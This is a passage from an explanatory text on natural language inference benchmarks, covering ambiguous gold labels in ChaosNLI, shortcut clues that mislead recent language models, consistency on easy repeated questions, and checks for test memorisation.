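Some of the remaining errors are not clearly errors, because people disagree about the correct label. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. The best models of the time were almost always right when people strongly agreed, and barely better than guessing when they did not. The pairs that divided people accounted for most of the models' common errors.

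In one example, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". Of the 100 people, 66 chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction. But MultiNLI's official label is neutral, perhaps because a job can be better without being more enjoyable, or there might have been a third campaign.

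An official label usually reflects only five opinions, so a minority view can easily win. If 32% of all readers would choose neutral, the probability that at least three out of five do so is:

10 × 0.32³ × 0.68² + 5 × 0.32⁴ × 0.68 + 0.32⁵ ≈ 0.19

About one in five groups of five annotators would therefore choose neutral as the gold label for this pair, and a model that agreed with most people would then be marked wrong.

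Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, used this pair to illustrate the "mistakes" of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest language model at the time. They read 40 of its MultiNLI errors and found some ambiguity in every one. They also rescored its answers on the ChaosNLI pairs, replacing the original label with the majority of the 100 labels. This changed 32% of the MultiNLI labels and 25% of the SNLI labels. The model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7% on MultiNLI and from 64.6% to 67.3% on SNLI.

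These percentages don't apply to either dataset as a whole, because the ChaosNLI pairs are much harder than average. The model also often disagreed with the majority, as the remaining errors show. Still, a model with about 90% accuracy on MultiNLI may have little room for improvement, and a higher score could mean that it has learned to predict the opinions of a few crowdworkers.

The models had more room to improve on Adversarial NLI. Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral base models, which had been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. None scored above 70% on the dataset's third round, even with several examples in the input.

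### Scores in 2026

Recent scores on these tests are rare. According to Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, developers of large language models now usually report broader tests of knowledge and reasoning instead. The most useful recent comparison comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight language models without training them on NLI. These are six of them, with RoBERTa for comparison:

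| Model | MultiNLI | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for each test | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

Qwen and Grok beat RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI by about 20 points, although RoBERTa had trained on that dataset and they were given no examples from it. Part of the difference may again be because workers wrote most of the test to fool RoBERTa. Even so, a model with 27 billion parameters now correctly labels most of the examples that the best models of 2019 got wrong.

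Grok was the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, and the only one that did better on Adversarial NLI than on MultiNLI. Its low MultiNLI score may partly reflect doubtful labels and unfamiliar labelling habits rather than poor reading. The researchers tested it on only 400 examples from each set, so its scores are less precise than the other models' scores.

Large language models also still make mistakes on HANS, a simple test of grammar, at least when they answer immediately. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-235B three MultiNLI examples in its input and measured 88.6% on MultiNLI and 79.8% on HANS. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.9% and 69.9%. Both models do far better than BERT did in 2019 on pairs where shared words are misleading.

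### Several misleading clues at once

Sun and colleagues found traces of the old shortcuts in GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. They tested it on MultiNLI pairs with a high proportion of shared words, using equal numbers of pairs with each label. GPT-5.1 labelled 43% of the pairs as entailment, though only 33% had that label in the dataset. This bias is small compared with BERT's on HANS. Some of it may come from doubtful labels, since pairs that share nearly all their words but are not entailments are rare in MultiNLI.

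The researchers then combined five clues that all made GPT-5.1 more likely to answer "entailment". The hypothesis was shorter than the premise, shared most of its words, was similar in meaning, contained a word such as "might" or "probably", and used "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. In one example, the premise is about a constable called Alex who patrols a city, and the hypothesis begins "He probably patrols". Sun and colleagues consider neutral the correct label because Alex could be a woman.

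They built 6,000 such pairs from templates, and another 6,000 with only three of the five clues:

| Model | Three clues, immediate answer | Three clues, with reasoning | Five clues, immediate answer | Five clues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

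All four models did worse with five clues than with three, and reasoning raised their five-clue scores by only 0.6 to 2.3 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that several simple clues pointing the same way still mislead large language models.

However, every neutral pair in the five-clue set depends on whether "he" could be someone other than the person in the premise. SNLI's workers assumed that both sentences described the same scene, and anyone who assumed the same here would naturally take "he" to be Alex. A reader who did this and got everything else right would score only 67%. Sun and colleagues report no human scores, so we don't know how many people would agree with the neutral labels. This objection doesn't explain all the errors, because the models also did worse on contradictions than on entailments, and those labels don't depend on Alex's gender.

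### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model that can answer a question may still fail when someone asks it again or changes a detail. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this with 544 text and image questions that most people can answer easily, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. In one picture, for example, the task is to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

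The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. This measure resembles consistency on a contrast set, but it also requires repeated tries.

A consistency score is lower than an ordinary one unless all the errors fall on the same questions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all four right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The drop to 85.8% therefore doesn't prove that small changes in wording make the models fail, though it matters to anyone who needs a correct answer every time.

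Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Most of the remaining failures therefore have little to do with the clues that crowdworkers left in SNLI or SQuAD. Kelly and colleagues also selected easy tasks that models had failed, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. Newer models are already improving on these questions, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reports significant progress over the previous six months.

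### Could the models have memorised the tests?

Large language models learn mainly from text unrelated to SNLI or SQuAD, so their successes do not show that those datasets were good enough training data. SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI have also been public for years, so a model may have seen the test examples with their answers.

Madaan and colleagues pretrained two models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and searched the training text for sequences from the tests to check whether the models had already seen them. Leaving out the test examples with matches barely changed the scores on SNLI and MultiNLI. The check was less conclusive for Adversarial NLI, because nearly all of its examples contained some matching text, probably from the public passages its workers had used.

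Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for memorisation in a different way. They deleted every noun from the test pairs, which often leaves a person unable to choose a label. A model that had memorised a pair might still recognise it. To compare models with different scores, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (ordinary score − chance)

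GPT-4o's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 81.5% to roughly 60% when the pairs were damaged. The second figure is corrected for the model's tendency to give most of the damaged pairs the same answer. Chance is 33%, so R is about 56. For the seven language models that answered immediately, R was 36 to 70 on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 on Adversarial NLI.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the difference. The public pretraining data of the OLMo models contained text from 72% of the premises in the first round of Adversarial NLI and 21% of those in MultiNLI, yet the models did worse without nouns on Adversarial NLI. The data rarely contained long hypotheses from either dataset. The models also did no better on damaged pairs whose premises had appeared in the data.

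The researchers then wrote a test that no model could have seen, using sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for these sentences, some following MultiNLI's instructions and others following instructions that ruled out well-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the pairs written to avoid clues. When they instead removed small grammatical words such as "not", which carry many of the clues, the models kept more of their performance on the pairs written to avoid them.

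Even with new sentences, therefore, MultiNLI's way of writing examples still produces pairs that a model can partly solve without the information a person would need. But this result, like a hypothesis-only baseline, doesn't show how much the models rely on the clues when they can read both sentences in full.
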